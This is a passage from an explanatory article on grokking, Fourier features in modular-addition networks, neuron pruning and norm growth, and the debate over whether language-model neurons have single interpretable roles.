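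In the most extreme case, with ten times the usual weight decay and small starting weights, Manning-Coe and colleagues could remove 95% of the weights with a 5% drop in accuracy. The mean inverse participation ratio in that case was nearly ten times lower. They interpret this as the wave representation breaking down.

The same numbers could arise if most neurons' weights had shrunk to near zero. Only about 6% of a pure cosine's values are smaller in magnitude than a tenth of its amplitude, so removing 95% of the weights would destroy cosine neurons unless most neurons were already near zero. Suppose 5% of the neurons have clean waves and a ratio of 0.5, while the other 95% have shrunk without forming a wave and have a ratio of 0.02, about the value for random weights. The mean ratio is then about 0.04, even though the waves in the first group are as clean as before. The averages can't distinguish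 this from a real breakdown of the waves, but a plot of each neuron's norm against its ratio could.

During training, tolerance to pruning peaked soon after the networks generalized and then fell, while the inverse participation ratio kept rising as the weights became more wave-like. In the grokking networks, peak tolerance was 67% above its final value. Frequency concentration therefore doesn't measure how many weights can be removed, even on modular addition.

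### Two experiments on magnets

Manning-Coe and colleagues also trained image-recognition networks on the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet. Each input is a 16 × 16 grid of spins that point up or down, and the network classifies the grid as ordered or disordered. The task is designed so that the useful feature is the grid's energy, which rises with the number of pairs of neighboring spins that point in opposite directions.

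Every neuron in the final hidden layer tracked this energy, whether or not the network grokked, so the neurons did not specialize as the frequency clusters do. In the grokking networks, the neurons did not track energy more closely as the delay went on, whereas the waves in the addition networks did improve. A geometric measure of the training path suggested that nearly uniform weight decay dominated the delay. Uniform decay lowers every neuron's norm without pruning within or between neurons.

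In *Grokking in the Ising Model*, Hutchison and Yevick (2025) found considerable pruning with a different network and task. Their network had four hidden layers of 48 ReLU neurons and sorted 8 × 8 grids into four energy ranges. They multiplied the usual starting weights by seven to delay the rise in test accuracy. As test accuracy rose between epochs 10,000 and 17,000, many neurons became inactive and many weights approached zero, particularly in the deeper layers. The network changed little afterward.

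These counts show that weight disappeared, but they don't show whether any neuron grew. Theory had also not predicted a pattern for this network's neurons. When Hutchison and Yevick added dropout in another experiment, training and test accuracy rose together while the number of significant neurons stayed roughly constant. Like the addition networks with fixed outgoing norms, these networks could generalize without losing neurons.

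### Recurrent networks and kernel machines

Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a network that reads a, b and an equals sign in sequence, updating a state of 256 numbers after each symbol. The network learned addition mod 113 from 30% of the pairs and reached nearly zero test loss after about 4,000 epochs.

Frequencies 6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54 carried most of the signal. The same six appeared in the embedding, the unembedding and the state at every step. Networks trained on 30% to 70% of the table used six to eight frequencies. This fits the idea that a shared embedding limits the number of frequencies, since every unit in the recurrent network reads from the same embedding. It also weakens any explanation that depends on attention, which this network doesn't have.

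Rangamani's network used tanh, which generalized poorly in Wang and colleagues' one-hidden-layer networks because it has no curvature at zero. Tanh probably worked better in Rangamani's network because the equals sign and the previous state can push a unit's input away from zero, to a part of the curve that bends. Rangamani did not test this explanation.

Deleting any one of the six frequencies from the unembedding left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. Deleting more of them had a much larger effect:

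| Frequencies deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 47 | 100% |
| 47, 29 | 100% |
| 47, 29, 54 | 87.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6 | 28.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6, 15 | 6.2% |
| All six | 0.9% |

This is strong evidence that the waves compute the answer, but we learn little from it about neuron growth. Rangamani analyzed the finished network and matched the frequencies to the unembedding's singular vectors, which are directions that combine many units. Twelve of these directions were enough for full accuracy, and they formed six pairs with one frequency each. In the other matrices, even the singular vectors mixed frequencies. For example, the embedding's strongest singular vector combined frequencies 47 and 29. A single unit's large norm may therefore be hard to assign to one frequency.

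Some systems learn modular arithmetic without any neurons. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) describes experiments with recursive feature machines, which alternate between two steps. The machine first fits a kernel predictor, which computes outputs for new inputs based on their similarity to the training inputs. It then measures which input directions most affect the predictions and gives them more weight when it computes similarity in the next round. Test accuracy starts near zero and then rises quickly to 100%, although the machine never uses gradient descent.

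The kernel machine's learned matrices are made of circulant blocks, in which each row is the row above shifted one place, as in (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2). Multiplying a sine or cosine wave by a circulant matrix can change the wave's height and phase, but not its frequency. Neural networks trained on modular arithmetic also learned block-circulant features, which suggests that the task's shift symmetry favors these features in quite different learners. The kernel machine has no neuron norms, so growth of individual neurons can't be necessary for delayed generalization.

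### How many neurons fade in a language model

Sager and colleagues also tested the survival condition in a language model with about 30 million weights. It has six blocks, each with 1,536 hidden units, and learned to predict text from 393 million tokens of short children's stories. They applied the same threshold for nearly unused units within each block:

| Training | Nearly unused units | Participation ratio | Validation loss |
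|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, coupled decay | 24% | 0.74 | 1.378 |
| Adam, decay adjusted to each unit's gradient | 1.3% | 0.99 | 1.367 |
| AdamW | 0.9% | 0.99 | 1.330 |

The model has 9,216 of these units, so about 2,200 were nearly unused with coupled decay and about 80 with AdamW. Most of the unused units were in the first two blocks, where about half of the units faded. As in modular addition, they lost their outgoing weights first.

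The choice of optimizer thus has a similar effect on text and on modular addition. But AdamW gave the lowest loss while keeping more than 99% of the units in use, so good performance on text doesn't require most neurons' weights to shrink to near zero. At a participation ratio of 0.99, outgoing norms typically differ from their mean by only about 10%. If the units in this model specialize, they must do so mostly through changes in the relative values of their weights, not through large differences in norm.

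This comparison covers only norms at the end of training, so some units might have grown early and others caught up later. The model is also tiny by current standards, but neurons can fade in larger models too. Sager and colleagues cite Dewulf and colleagues (2026), who found that persistently small updates can leave neurons dead in large language models trained with Muon, a newer optimizer.

Merrill and colleagues had already suggested that selective norm growth might help explain abilities that appear suddenly in large language models. They cited one study in which the weights of T5, a language model, grew steadily during training, and another in which a small set of very large weights in pretrained models had a dominant effect on predictions. The first study concerns overall rather than selective growth, and the second doesn't show when the large weights grew or whether their growth coincided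 with a new ability. Merrill and colleagues left open whether selective norm growth helps explain these abilities.

### Whether a neuron is the right unit in a language model

We can describe a neuron in a modular addition network by its dominant frequency. Researchers have long doubted that neurons in language models have such clear roles, because many respond to several apparently unrelated things. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons in these models do have clear roles.

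Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In a preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he found that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In the older GPT-2 XL, he found one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), likewise describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to summarize.

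Neel Nanda, the lead author of the transformer study of modular addition, disagrees with part of this, arguing that Cammarata's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose and that several of the examples still seem to have more than one, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reported. According to the Hindustan Times article, Nanda is also concerned that explaining some of what a neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture. If a neuron has several jobs, its norm combines them, just as the norm of a neuron with several frequencies does.

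Cammarata also writes about neurons that "grow", meaning that they come to respond to a wider range of related inputs. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy" and later to "do it yourself". Its weight norm could have risen, fallen or stayed the same, so these examples are not evidence of norm growth.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of only what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, makes the same contribution to prompts that have little in common. It promotes the name "John" when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel and when one concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program.

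Each neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its current activation, to the model's running internal state. The outgoing norm is the length of that vector, so for a given activation, doubling the norm doubles the neuron's contribution. But a neuron with a long vector may rarely activate, so a useful comparison must multiply the outgoing norm by the neuron's typical activation, as Sager and colleagues' additional measure does.

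Norms are also less straightforward in these models because a neuron often has two incoming weight vectors. If x is the internal state, g and u the incoming vectors and d the outgoing one, the neuron adds

SiLU(g · x) (u · x) d,

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. Doubling u and halving d leaves this contribution unchanged but halves the outgoing norm. Multiplying the norms of u and d removes this ambiguity. The vector g needs separate treatment, because SiLU doesn't simply double when its input doubles.

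Even with a good measure of size, testing single neurons may not show whether the neurons that grow implement a general solution. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represent related concepts, so the fact is spread out but still interpretable. The growing neurons could therefore matter even if deleting the largest one had no effect, and a fair test would delete the whole group.

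Testing whether growing neurons match a known basis is harder in language models than in modular addition, because language has no agreed equivalent of the 56 frequencies for p = 113. Researchers can describe a neuron after training, but they can't yet calculate what share of its weight matches a predicted pattern. They could make that comparison if they gave a language model a narrower task with a known structure, such as modular arithmetic written as text.

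Neurons can already be compared between checkpoints. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the original model to find which neurons were behind newly trained behavior. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons learned in pretraining. The small addition networks instead learned subtraction partly by recruiting nearly unused neurons. If larger models trained with AdamW also have few unused neurons, they would have less capacity to learn this way.

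Merrill and colleagues' design could extend this to norm growth. Researchers could identify the neurons that support an ability in a finished model, trace their norms back through saved checkpoints and compare them with the norms of random neurons from the same layers. As with frequency clusters, they would also need to select neurons at an early checkpoint and follow them forward, because choosing neurons by how they end up can bias the comparison.
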